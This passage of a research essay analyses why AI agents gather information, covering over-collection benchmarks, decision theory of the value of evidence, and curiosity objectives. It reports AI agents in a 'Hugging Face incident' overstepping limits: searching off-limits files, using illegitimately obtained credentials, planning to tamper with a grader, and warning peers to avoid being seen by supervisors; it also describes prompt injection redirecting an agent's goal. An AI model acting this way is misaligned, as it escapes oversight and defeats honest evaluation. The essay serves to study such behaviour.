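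Agents that ask for clarification may ask for too much or too little. In *LHAW* (2026), an AI judge classified the questions that agents asked a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, whereas Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. In software tasks, unnecessary questions waste the user's effort and fill the context with irrelevant material, according to *Asking What Matters* (2026). Tests with simulated users probably understate the burden on real users, because a simulated user answers at once and never loses patience.

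Better questions might do little to keep agents within their constraints. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates what would happen if agents received the clarification they request. When the instructions left the goal unclear, the estimated completion rate rose by 15.4 percentage points. When the instructions left the constraints unclear, estimated completion rose by only 1.2 points and compliance with the constraints by 4.5. These estimates suggest that agents' questions mostly help them complete the task.

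### Opening data the task does not need

An agent can also gather too much from the files and records around it. *PrivacyPeek* is a useful test of this over-collection because agents could complete every task by a permitted route. Nothing blocked them, and no malicious user or planted instruction pushed them to collect more. Zhang and colleagues also limited each run to six steps, which left little time for unnecessary searching.

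The rate rose with model size in both families, from 7% to 16% to 29% across three Llama models and from 11% to 18% to 21% across three Qwen models. Failure to complete the task explains part of the low rates, since a model that gives up early opens fewer files. It does not explain most of the difference, because the pattern remains when the researchers count only completed tasks, for which the three Llama rates were 8%, 17% and 31%.

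Some of these accesses hardly count as looking for information. An agent that requests every field of a record makes a single call and avoids having to choose the fields it needs, while an agent that opens an unrelated staff list takes an extra step to do so. *PrivacyPeek* counts both, so its overall rate overstates how often agents look for information. The records are also synthetic, and the newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

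### Stopping early and ranging widely

In bandits, many of these models tried too few options. In the Hugging Face incident, agents with impossible tasks searched far beyond their assignment. One simple rule can produce both patterns. Let m be the best payoff an agent has had so far and u the payoff it expects from something untried. It tries something new only when

u > m

If the agent expects an untried button to give a reward half the time, and its current button has given one 60% of the time, it stays with the current button even if a better one exists. If the agent instead has a task to complete and every permitted method has failed, m is zero, and any untried file or server with even a small chance of helping is worth trying, as long as trying has no downside. The agent keeps going until it succeeds, runs out of steps, or has nothing left to try. This produces a long and wide search,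 even though the rule contains no term for information.

Austin and colleagues saw more exploration after negative payoffs, which fits this rule. The repeats in Karim and Keon's laboratory roughly fit it too. The software rejected most of the new variants the agents proposed, but a known variant usually gave a reading, so an agent that treated a reading as success would have had reason to repeat known variants. Those agents also had no alternatives, whereas an agent with a command line and a network connection has many untried options when its first method fails.

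An agent with a general drive to know would try the untested buttons in a bandit, where one round is enough to resolve an unknown, and would not keep repeating measurements that are already exact. It would also choose options because it was uncertain about them, which psychologists call directed exploration. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reviews research showing that people mix directed exploration with random tries. The bandit and laboratory results are evidence against agents having such a drive in every setting.

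These experiments do not rule out a narrower habit. Training on computer tasks may reward an agent for opening files without teaching it to try untested buttons, and the experiments did not test the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The rule also does not explain why agents in *PrivacyPeek* opened unneeded files when a permitted route would have worked. Convenience may explain the over-broad requests, but some of the other accesses could come from a habit of looking or from caution about missing something.

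### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could tell these explanations apart by giving an agent the same task many times and varying three things. For example, the agent might have to report a sales figure from a shared folder that contains the figure in only half the runs. A second folder would contain either data that would help or data that plainly would not, and the instructions would either permit the agent to use that folder or forbid it. The researcher would then count how often the agent opens something it does not need in each of the eight conditions.

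With the second folder off-limits, the main explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Solvable, useless data | Solvable, useful data | Unsolvable, useless data | Unsolvable, useful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent seeks what would help the task | few | some, as a shortcut or a check | few | many |
| The agent searches widely when stuck | few | few | many | many |
| The agent looks whether or not it helps | many | many | many | many |

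The first and third columns are the most informative. If an agent opens useless data only when the task is unsolvable, being stuck triggers the search. If it does so just as often when it already has the figure, it has either a habit of opening files or a drive to know. The researcher could distinguish these two by adding files that duplicate text already in the agent's context, since only an agent with the habit would open them.

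Runs that permit access to the second folder show how much the agent looks when no rule forbids it. Comparing them with runs that forbid access shows how much the rule restrains the agent. A further variation would tell the agent what to do when stuck. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a benchmark on agents that choose tools with more access than they need, includes a prompt telling the agent to retry a failed tool or try another at the same level of access before moving to a higher one. If adding that instruction stopped most of the wide searching, the searching would more likely be due to missing guidance than to a fixed drive.

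The experiment needs file names and descriptions that make clear which data are useless, because an agent would otherwise have to open the files to find out. Unsolvable runs also tend to last longer, which gives the agent more chances to open something, so the researcher should compare the same number of steps in every condition. About 200 runs per condition would usually be enough to detect a rise in unneeded access from 10% to 20%. Eight conditions would then take 1,600 runs per model, not many more than the 1,182 cases on which *PrivacyPeek* tested each model.

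Researchers have already run parts of this design. *PrivacyPeek* and the benchmark by Cao and colleagues both cover solvable tasks. In the benchmark, the forbidden data were useful and a permitted route was supposed to suffice. Xie and colleagues varied whether a question had an answer, but their agents had no forbidden source. None of these studies varies all three factors, and comparing them with one another would mix the effect of being stuck with the effects of different models and tasks. In the Hugging Face incident, agents had unsolvable tasks and off-limits data that may have been useful, but OpenAI had no matching group of agents whose surroundings differed in only one respect.

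## Information as a means: what knowing is worth to an agent with a goal

Under the simple rule in the last section, an agent compares only expected payoffs and places no value on learning. An agent that plans one step further also counts how an observation could improve its next choice. The value of information is the increase in an agent's expected payoff from observing something before it chooses. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) credits Ronald Howard with first defining it, in 1966.

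Suppose an agent has to set up a program that works under only one of two settings. The agent gives the first setting a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. A right choice earns 10 points and a wrong one earns none, so guessing the first setting earns 6 on average. Knowing the right setting would guarantee 10, so the knowledge is worth 4 points, and the agent does better than guessing if it can get the answer for a deduction of less than 4. It can find the answer in a log it is allowed to read, with 1 point deducted for time and effort, which leaves 9. It can also find the answer in an off-limits file, with only 0.2 deducted, which leaves 9.8.

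An observation can carry information and still be worth nothing. Take a test that identifies the right setting 55% of the time. If it points to the second setting, the agent's belief in the first falls from 60% to about 55%, and the agent still picks the first. If it points to the first, the agent makes the same choice with more confidence. The information gain is about 0.007 bits, but the value is zero because neither result changes the choice. A test that is right a fraction r of the time is worth

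10 × (r − 0.6)

if r is above 0.6, and nothing if r is between 0.5 and 0.6. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth 2.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected payoff. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence, if every probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that the extra evidence leads to better decisions. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage gave his own proof in 1954.

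Let P(e) be the probability of result e, and let U(a | e) be the expected payoff of act a once the agent has seen e. An agent that looks first expects

Σ P(e) · max U(a | e)

because it can pick the best act for each result. An agent that chooses without looking expects

max Σ P(e) · U(a | e)

because it has to pick one act for all results. The agent that looks could always ignore the result and take that same act, so the first quantity can't be smaller than the second. They are equal only if one act is best whatever the result. With the 80% test, the result points to the first setting 56% of the time, and following it then pays about 8.6. It points to the second 44% of the time, and following it pays about 7.3. The average is 8, compared with 6 for guessing.

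Good applied the same argument to evidence that an agent already holds. He treated the evidence as a record and consulting it as one more observation, which is worth making if it takes negligible time and effort. By that reasoning, a language-model agent should reread its notes before it acts, as long as rereading takes almost no time or compute.

The theorem gives an agent no reason to avoid useless observations that are free, because they leave its expected payoff unchanged. If opening files is free, for example, an agent could open every file it can reach without lowering its expected payoff.

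### Where the premises fail

The proof needs four premises. The first is that looking uses up no time or other resources, and the second is that it does not change the payoff of any act. The third is that the agent can tell the possible results apart and updates its beliefs on them by Bayes' rule. The fourth is that, after looking, the agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff, judged by the same standard as before.

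Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that information is "free" only if getting it takes no time and means giving up no other opportunity, as well as costing no money. Delay alone can make looking a mistake. If searching the log takes ten minutes and a right choice is worth only 5 by then, looking first yields at most 5, while guessing at once yields 6.

Looking can also change how much each act is worth. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who could first read a summary of the novel's plot. The summary would spoil the novel, so the reader does better to choose without it. Being observed has a similar effect. Suppose a supervisor might see the agent reading the log and take the task away. Reading the log then yields 9 minus ten times the probability of losing the task, so guessing is better if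 that probability is above 0.3. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that warned newcomers not to look at their flags believed that looking would make them lose the task.

Schwarz also describes a case where an agent loses by looking, even though looking changes nothing in the world. A reliable predictor has filled one of two boxes. If it predicted that the agent would check the weather before choosing, it put $1 in the black box; otherwise it put $2 in the white box. The agent considers the two predictions equally likely. Without checking, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it checks, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this and takes the black box, which was worth only $0.50 by the agent's original odds. The example assumes causal decision theory, under which an agent rates its acts only by what they would cause.

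Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample concerns evidence that the agent cannot identify exactly. A clock without markings has one hand with 60 possible positions, and the agent can judge the hand's position only to within one. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so the evidence favours the wrong answer to whether the position is odd or even, and the same happens at every other position. The agent can buy a bet on "odd" or on "even" for 60 cents, and a winning bet pays $1. It should buy neither before looking, but after looking it buys the losing one. This result is disputed, because an agent that gave enough weight to the middle position would gain by looking. Uncertain evidence alone does not cause the problem, since *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's result to agents that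 update on uncertain information by Richard Jeffrey's rule.

Evidence can also change the agent's goal. Schwarz explicitly assumes that the agent's basic desires stay the same, an assumption that is easy to overlook when the agent is a person reading a weather forecast. But a language-model agent receives its instructions and its evidence as text in the same context. If a web page names the right setting but also contains a planted instruction, the agent may end up working for whoever planted it. If this happens with probability q and the original task then earns nothing, reading the page is worth 10(1 − q) by the original goal, so guessing is better when q is above 0.4. An agent whose goal had changed would not notice the loss, because it would judge the result by its new goal.

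### Permission as a cost or a constraint

In the log-and-file example, an agent that cares only about getting the setting right at low cost opens the off-limits file, because 9.8 beats 9. Permission plays no part in that calculation. A penalty for opening the file brings it in:

| Option | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Read the permitted log | 9 | 9 | 9 |
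| Open the off-limits file | 9.8 | 8.8 | 5.8 |

The log becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds 0.8. Without the log, the agent compares the file with guessing, and guessing is better only if the penalty exceeds 3.8. A penalty of 1 would therefore deter the agent from using the file only when the log gives it a permitted route. An unsolvable task leaves no permitted route, so it makes rule-breaking more attractive even if the agent's attitude to rules stays the same.

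These figures are the penalties the agent expects. If it thinks only one in ten such accesses will be detected, the penalty for a detected access has to exceed 8 with the log available and 38 without it. Without the log, the penalty needed also rises with the stakes. If a right choice is worth 100, guessing yields 60 and the file 99.8, so the expected penalty has to exceed 39.8. With the log available, the threshold stays at 0.8, because both sources give the same answer and the agent compares only their costs. A developer may therefore achieve more by providing a permitted source than by raising the penalty.

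A constraint removes the file from the agent's options. Developers can impose one through access controls, or try to train an agent that never treats a forbidden source as an option. The agent then reads the log or guesses, however much the file would be worth. A constraint can also cover one act and leave out a related one. METR describes an agent that refrained on ethical grounds from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had obtained illegitimately.

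Permission affects an agent's behaviour only if it changes the agent's payoff or limits its choices. A sentence in the prompt does neither unless training has made the model act on such sentences.

The same reasoning applies to asking for permission. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that the file is off-limits, with a penalty of 4 if it is. Reading the log yields 9, and opening the file without asking yields 7.8 on average. An agent that asks first can open the file if the answer is yes and read the log if it is no, which yields 9.4 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.4. If the penalty is zero, asking is worth nothing, because the agent's payoff doesn't depend on permission and it opens the file whatever the answer.

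### A test that uses only the causal structure

The calculations above need numbers, which developers seldom have. Everitt and colleagues show how much they can work out from causes alone. A causal influence diagram is a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. Some nodes are facts about the world, one is the agent's decision, and one or more are its payoff. An arrow means that one thing causally affects another, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent observes something before deciding. For the two-settings example, the diagram is:

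Setting → Log → Choice → Payoff
Setting → Payoff
Setting → File

The agent sees the log but not the file. We can test whether the file could be worth seeing by adding an arrow from File to Choice and looking for a path from File to Payoff that stays open given the choice and everything else the agent observes. The path can follow arrows in either direction. It normally closes if it passes through something the agent observes. But where two arrows on the path point into the same node, the path is closed unless the agent observes that node or one of its effects. Here the path from File back to Setting and on to Payoff is open because the agent does not observe the setting directly, so the file could have value. If the agent did observe the setting directly, the path would close and the file would be worthless for any set of numbers.

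Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the diagram alone can be more precise. If the test finds no open path, the observation never has value. If it finds one, the observation has value for some set of numbers consistent with the diagram, but not necessarily for the actual numbers. In the example, the diagram allows for the file to have value, but the log always names the right setting, so an agent that has read the log gains nothing from the file.

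Their own example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender has no effect on the grade. Under the test, the school may be worth knowing but gender is not. Race adds nothing once the system sees the school, but it becomes worth knowing if the designers hide the school from the system. Closing off one source can therefore make another valuable, much as removing the log does for the file.

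When the decision is whether to open the file, the diagram can also include a node for whether the user allows it. If nothing connects that node to the payoff, the test assigns no value to knowing what the user allows. A penalty for opening the file without permission adds an arrow from that node to the payoff, so finding out what the user allows becomes worthwhile.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, uses the term "observation incentive" for a positive value of information. The term is stronger than the test behind it, which identifies what an optimal agent could use but not how strong the incentive is or whether a real system responds to it. The 2021 results also cover only a single decision and exclude observations that the decision itself brings about. An agent that gathers its own data makes many decisions,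 and most of its observations result from earlier ones. The analyst therefore has to treat looking and acting as separate decisions, which is harder when one action does both, as in dual control.

### Whether most goals make information useful

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 argued for what is now called instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. Information is a natural candidate for such an intermediate goal. Good's theorem seems to support this, since the proof holds whatever the payoff represents. An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess can both expect to do at least as well with an extra observation as without it, provided the observation takes no time or resources.

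However, information can leave an agent no worse off without making it better off. For some goals, the best action is the same whatever the facts are. An agent whose goal is to print a given sentence, for example, has little to learn. When the best action does depend on the facts, the relevant facts differ between goals, so a file that is valuable for one goal is usually irrelevant to another. Agents with different goals are more likely to converge on wanting information that is useful in many plans, such as login credentials or how a grader works. In the Hugging Face incident, agents with different tasks did want the same facts about the grader. But they all had the same kind of goal, to pass the same test, so the incident provides little evidence about goals in general.

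The philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that something would be useful for most goals from the stronger claim that agents with those goals will pursue it. An agent may pass up a useful thing because the drawbacks of getting it outweigh its value, or because it has a better option. In the example, knowing the setting is always worth 4, yet the agent leaves the file alone when the log is available and the penalty is above 0.8. A constraint has the same effect whatever the size of the penalty.

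Inferring that an agent will seek information because it is useful also assumes that the agent chooses by expected payoff. Many language models do so only roughly, as the bandit experiments showed. The argument from instrumental convergence therefore gives a reason to expect a competent agent to seek information when it is easy to get and unrestricted. The argument does not establish a drive to know that would persist if information became hard to get or useless.

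### When the search should stop

If information is only a means, an agent should stop looking when no answer would change its choice. In the example, an agent that has read the log has no reason to open the file, even with permission, because opening it carries a penalty of 0.2 and the file can only repeat what the agent knows. The prediction holds only if looking carries some penalty, however small. Without one, an agent that continues does as well as one that stops, so continued reading is evidence against the account only if it uses up something the agent needs, such as steps or space in its context.

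The prediction also has to cover series of observations. Suppose the agent uses tests that are right 80% of the time and cost 0.2 each, and its first result favours the setting it already preferred. Its belief rises from 60% to about 86%. One contrary result would bring the belief back to 60%, which would not change the choice. Two contrary results would bring it down to about 27% and reverse the choice. The possibility of that reversal is worth about 0.57. The agent can run a second test, and a third only if the second disagrees with the first, at an expected cost of about 0.26, so continuing is worthwhile. An observer who asked only whether the second result could change the choice would wrongly call the second test pointless.

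An agent that checks again may therefore be acting sensibly, and a researcher needs to know what resources the check uses and what options the agent has left before calling it excessive. In Karim and Keon's simulated laboratory, models repeated noise-free measurements, which was clearly excessive because each repeat used resources and none could change a choice.

### The experiment that an agent dropped

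According to METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, the agent that deleted its trip-wire minutes before submitting had written out something close to this calculation. The agent, known as 49903 on the message board, had been the first to propose these scripts for reporting on the grader. Near the end of its run, it prepared a more ambitious one. METR thinks it hoped to test a way of tampering with the grader by wrapping tar, a standard program, which might have let an agent pass without the flag that the others had worked out.

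The agent already had that flag and was more than 90% confident in the evidence for it. It put the risk that the script would sabotage its own task above 10%. It then revised both figures, writing that the tampering would help in fewer than 5% of cases and that the risk might exceed 20%, and decided against the experiment.

With the first pair of figures, tampering could either raise or lower the agent's chance of passing. If the flag works 90% of the time, tampering can raise that chance by at most 10 percentage points, while a 10% risk of sabotage lowers it by 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 points. With the revised figures, tampering clearly lowers the chance, because it gains at most 5 points and loses about 0.2 × 0.95, or 19 points. The agent also noted that the tampering would not use the specified flaw, so a strict grader would fail it anyway, which makes the gain even smaller. Like any trip-wire,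 the script could not have improved any of the agent's own later choices.

The decision fits the account but is weak evidence for it, because a generally cautious agent would have done the same. The agent's estimates also doubled within a few sentences, so it may have settled on them after making the decision. Even so, the agent weighed the experiment against its task, and it considered the risk too high to take just to satisfy its curiosity about the grader.

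The behaviour of other agents is harder to explain. Some set trip-wires even though they expected never to see the result, reasoning that doing so was altruistic. One had a very large budget left and worried that ending its run early would forfeit its chance of passing. Others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning that its chance might already be near zero. The agent may have had little to lose, but its payoff has to include the success of other agents to explain why it agreed.

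Including other agents' success in the payoff explains the volunteers but makes the refusal harder to explain. If 49903 had counted 300 other agents' tasks equally with its own, an improvement of one percentage point for each would have been worth three tasks, more than the one it stood to lose. It may have thought the result would be useless to them as well, or it may have cared less about them than the volunteers did. Both explanations are consistent with the transcripts. An account that adds a new term to the payoff whenever an agent does something unexpected can fit any behaviour, so a researcher would have to specify the payoff in advance. The researcher could then test it by telling some agents, credibly, that nobody will read their reports. Agents that gather information for others should then stop setting trip-wires.

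## Information as an end: curiosity, surprise and expected free energy

An agent that is rewarded for gaining information would keep gathering it even if nobody could use it. Developers can build such an agent by giving it an intrinsic reward, a bonus for novelty, prediction error or information gain that it receives whether or not it makes progress on its task.

Designers usually add a bonus for unfamiliar situations to help an agent learn tasks that give a reward only at the end. An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach that reward, and training then has no success to reinforce. The bonus gives the agent something to learn from on the way. Software can add the bonus to the agent's score during training. The bonus then stops when training ends, so any curiosity the agent shows in use is a learned habit. Alternatively, the agent can calculate the bonus while planning, afresh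 at every step, as it compares actions.

### Four objectives and three places to look

Suppose an agent is unsure about a hidden fact s. It can take an action a, which produces an observation o, and its model gives that observation a probability p(o | a). An agent that minimises surprise picks the action with the lowest expected value of

−ln p(o | a)

An agent that maximises prediction error picks the action with the highest expected error. If its model is accurate, this expected error is the entropy of the outcome.

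An agent that maximises information gain picks the action with the highest expected value of

D( p(s | o, a) ‖ p(s | a) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the belief after the observation differs from the belief before it. It is the average of ln(after ÷ before), weighted by the belief after the observation, and it is zero if the observation doesn't change the belief.

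An agent that minimises expected free energy picks the action with the lowest value of

G(a) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − expected information gain

E is the expected value, and p̃(o) expresses the agent's preferences as a probability distribution over observations, with higher probabilities for outcomes it prefers. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) treat this as perhaps the most important way to split up expected free energy, because it separates pursuing goals from pursuing information.

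Now suppose the agent can choose to look at a blank wall, a screen or an indicator. The wall always looks the same. The screen shows one of eight equally likely patterns, drawn afresh at each look. The indicator reliably shows whether a certain statement is true, and the agent initially gives that statement a 50% chance of being true. There are eleven possible observations, one from the wall, eight from the screen and two from the indicator.

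| In nats | Wall | Screen | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the outcome | 0 | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| G, all outcomes equally preferred | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.70 |
| G, wall three times as preferred as any other outcome | 1.47 | 2.56 | 1.87 |

The agent that minimises surprise looks at the wall, the one that maximises prediction error looks at the screen, and the one that maximises information gain looks at the indicator. With equal preferences, the agent that minimises expected free energy also looks at the indicator. It switches to the wall once its preference for the wall's outcome is more than twice its preference for each of the indicator's outcomes. At a ratio of two, the wall's advantage in log preference is ln 2, or about 0.69, which equals the information gained from the indicator.

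In expected free energy, the weight of information relative to goals depends on how the developer turns rewards into preferences. If p̃ is proportional to eʳ, where r is the reward, the agent prefers the indicator whenever the wall's advantage is below 0.69 reward units. If the developer first multiplies all rewards by ten, the agent prefers the indicator only when that advantage is below 0.07 of the original units. A developer can therefore make the same agent very curious or barely curious by rescaling its rewards.

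The objectives also lead to different behaviour after the first look at the indicator. The agent then knows the fact, so a second look has zero entropy and zero information gain. An agent that seeks information gain has no further reason to look anywhere, while one that seeks prediction error still expects 2.08 nats from every look at the screen, however many times it has looked.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

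In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using prediction error directly as a reward. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it became apparent almost at once that this attracts agents to random noise. Researchers still kept the idea because prediction error is easy to measure and noise is scarce in many simulated worlds.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested it in 54 environments, mostly Atari video games. Their agent received no score from the game. Its reward was

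−ln p(φ(next observation) | current observation, action)

where φ is a network that condenses the image into a shorter description. In practice they used the squared error of the prediction. As the agent's model learns to predict a familiar part of the game, the reward there shrinks and the agent does better by going elsewhere.

The best version of this agent outscored a randomly acting one in about 75% of the Atari games, although its training didn't use the score. In Breakout, for example, losing the last life resets the bricks to a pattern the agent has already learned to predict, so it learned to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity raises scores partly because designers arrange their games so that progress brings new sights. In a few games, where the score had little to do with exploring, the curious agent did worse than random play.

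Curiosity also helped with a task that gave its only reward at the end. The agent had to cross a virtual maze of nine rooms, starting in the room furthest from the goal. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received the curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. A random channel is unpredictable, so the agent could always produce prediction error by switching channels, and collect the bonus without making progress. This slowed learning drastically but did not always prevent it, at least when the agent also received a reward for the task. In long runs, the agents sometimes still came to reach the goal consistently.

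Predictable things can also trap such an agent. Burda and colleagues point out that a weak model, or a partial view of the environment, makes them look random. For instance, if a language model rewarded for prediction error could not remember or learn the contents of an encrypted file, the file would surprise it at every reading, even though the contents never changed.

One proposed remedy computes the error only on features of the world that the agent can affect. This protects against a television that changes by itself, but not against one that the agent can operate with a remote control. Methods that count visits to each state have avoided the television in small grid worlds, but counting becomes infeasible when nearly every state is new. A third remedy estimates how much of the error is irreducible noise and subtracts it. For the screen, the entropy of the outcome and the noise are both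 2.08 nats, so nothing remains. For the indicator, the noise is zero, so all 0.69 nats remain. These remainders are the information gains in the table, so if an agent could estimate noise perfectly, the second objective would become the third.

Researchers are still refining the prediction-error approach. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) trains one network to predict samples that a second network draws from a normal distribution, and uses statistics of the error to make the exploration bonus more consistent. The method assumes these distributions are independent across states, which may not be true for similar states, according to the paper.

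### Agents that avoid surprise

An agent that minimises surprise might be expected to do nothing. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, show that this depends on the environment. Their agent builds a model of the situations it has met so far in an episode, and its reward for arriving in a new situation s is

ln p(s)

A surprise-minimising agent receives a high reward for familiar situations and a low reward for strange ones. In Tetris, blocks keep falling and fill the board unless the player clears rows, so the agent can keep the board familiar only by playing well. After training, it played almost perfectly and never lost, although it never received the game's own reward. Two novelty-seeking agents trained for comparison built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their play got worse. In another test, a simulated human figure slid towards a cliff. The surprise-minimising agent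 learned to brace itself at the edge, while the novelty-seeking agents learned to jump off.

These environments suit the method because they become disordered if the agent does nothing. In a stable environment, the agent can keep surprise low by staying put, so Berseth and colleagues expected the method to do poorly in most Atari games. A novelty-seeking agent has the opposite problem in a disordered environment, where it can watch the changes without acting.

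An agent that avoids surprise may still look for information. In one test, enemies chased the agent through a building, and it could reach a safe room only through doors that moved between episodes. At first the agent didn't explore enough to find the room. With a bonus for reaching rarely visited states, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode in return for much less later. The information was a means of reaching the safe room, and an agent that started there would have had no reason to leave. Someone who saw only the search could easily mistake it for curiosity.

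Berseth and colleagues also added their reward to ordinary task rewards, which often sped up learning. They suggest it might discourage unusual behaviour when a developer has specified the task reward badly. In an agent that gathers its own data, a penalty for the unfamiliar might discourage a break-in, but it could equally discourage the agent from reading evidence that contradicts its beliefs.

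### Knowledge-seeking agents

Theorists have also defined agents that have no task and pursue only knowledge, with unlimited computing power. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes two of them. Both start with a list of environments they might be in and a probability for each. The entropy-seeking agent, which Laurent Orseau introduced in 2011, maximises the expected value of −ln ξ, where ξ is the probability of the agent's observations averaged over the listed environments, weighted by how probable each environment is. The information-seeking agent, which Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced in 2013, maximises the expected information gain about which environment it is in.

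If every environment on the list is deterministic, the two agents have the same objective. The agent can then be surprised only because it does not know which environment it is in, so every surprise helps it find out. Once the list includes random environments, the entropy-seeking agent seeks out noise instead of working out which environment it is in. This is the noisy television problem again, and it occurs even though the agent has a perfect learning algorithm. The agent in the maze therefore needed a different objective to avoid the television, because a better predictor would not have helped.

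According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments, which means that the gap between an agent's behaviour and the best possible behaviour, by the agent's own measure, shrinks to zero over time. Unlike ordinary agents, they do not have to give up any other reward to explore.

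No developer could run these agents exactly, since no computer can work through every computable environment. They are useful because they make the idea of information as an end precise. The information-seeking agent continues as long as there is anything left that it can learn, and its objective weights facts only by how much they reveal about the environment.

### The dark room

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated mainly with Karl Friston, holds that perception and action both reduce free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise. The obvious objection is that if people and animals only wanted to avoid surprise, they could find a dark, quiet room and stay there, but they don't.

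*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection that an agent minimising surprise would stay in a dark room, through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that surprise depends on what an organism expects under its model, which evolution and experience have shaped. A creature whose ancestors lived by moving around expects a varied world, so it finds a dark room surprising and leaves, while a cave animal expects darkness and stays. The dark room minimises the entropy of the sensations, H(s), but the theory concerns their entropy given the model, H(s | m).

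Suppose the agent expects, over its whole life, to see the blank wall 1% of the time, each pattern on the screen 10% of the time, and each reading of the indicator 9.5% of the time. The surprise is then 4.61 nats for the wall, 2.30 for each screen pattern and 2.35 for each indicator reading. The agent now leaves the wall, but it goes to the screen, where it learns nothing, because the screen's patterns are the least surprising. This reply can therefore explain why an organism avoids a dark room, but not why it looks for information. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, itself an active inference paper, treats these as two separate questions.

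The information theorist Christopher Thornton had already raised another objection in the conversation. He argued that the theory seems true by definition if its proponents can assume whatever expectations they like, but that without any assumed expectations it implies organisms behave very stupidly. Friston accepts the circularity and compares it to the one in natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. He regards the principle as a description of things that persist rather than a mechanism. The philosopher Andy Clark thinks it is an open empirical question how much of the human mind the principle explains and how much is due to accidents of evolution and culture.

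Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), argue that the reply assumes the answer in the priors. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay, then they dance because they predict that they won't stand still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good. Sun and Firestone compare these explanations to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding. Noam Chomsky had objected that such a claim is either false or so loose that it fits any behaviour, and Sun and Firestone think the same objection applies to explanations based on self-prediction.

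They also reject two simpler answers. Hunger would not drive a pure predictor out of the dark room, because hunger there is easy to predict. Exploring could improve an organism's predictions in the long run, but that doesn't explain everything people do, such as riding rollercoasters for the thrill of surprise.

Two letters defended the theory. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, describe goals as high-precision predictions, on which contrary evidence has little effect. Some are innate, such as predictions about the body's vital variables, while others come from habit or from parents and peers. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, rely on expected free energy, which favours curious actions that lead out of the room. They also say that the principle's lasting value is in generating testable hypotheses rather than in being proved or falsified.

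The two defences are often conflated. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* credits expected free energy with an elegant solution, but explains it by saying that humans don't expect to spend long periods in a dark room, though a bat might. That is Friston's original reply, and it does not depend on the information term. The philosopher Colin Klein is unconvinced for another reason, arguing in *What do predictive coders want?* that the principle may escape the problem only by becoming a highly idealised model that is literally false of real organisms. In a later letter supporting Sun and Firestone, Klein asks for an account that respects the brain's limits of space, speed and energy, rather than one that merely fits the behaviour.

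Sun and Firestone's objection is strongest when a theorist infers the priors from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. The developer of an active inference agent writes down its preferences beforehand, so an explanation based on them can turn out to be wrong. A language model contains no written distribution of preferred observations, so the claim that it opened a file because it "expected" to be well informed needs evidence other than the fact that it opened the file.

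### Where the information term comes from

The reply by Seth and colleagues works only if an agent that minimises free energy must also minimise expected free energy. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, written the same year by three of the reply's four authors, questions this assumption.

For present beliefs, free energy rises when a belief predicts the current observation badly, and also when the belief moves far from the prior. Millidge and colleagues keep this expression and apply it to a future observation, averaging over what the agent might see. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, is

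E[−ln p̃(o | s)] + expected information gain

The information gain now has a plus sign, so an agent that minimises this quantity is penalised for learning, which moves its belief away from the prior. Millidge and colleagues conclude that such an agent would pursue its goals while exploring as little as possible. They then show that expected free energy equals this quantity minus the information gain. The curiosity therefore comes from how expected free energy is defined and does not follow from minimising free energy over future outcomes.

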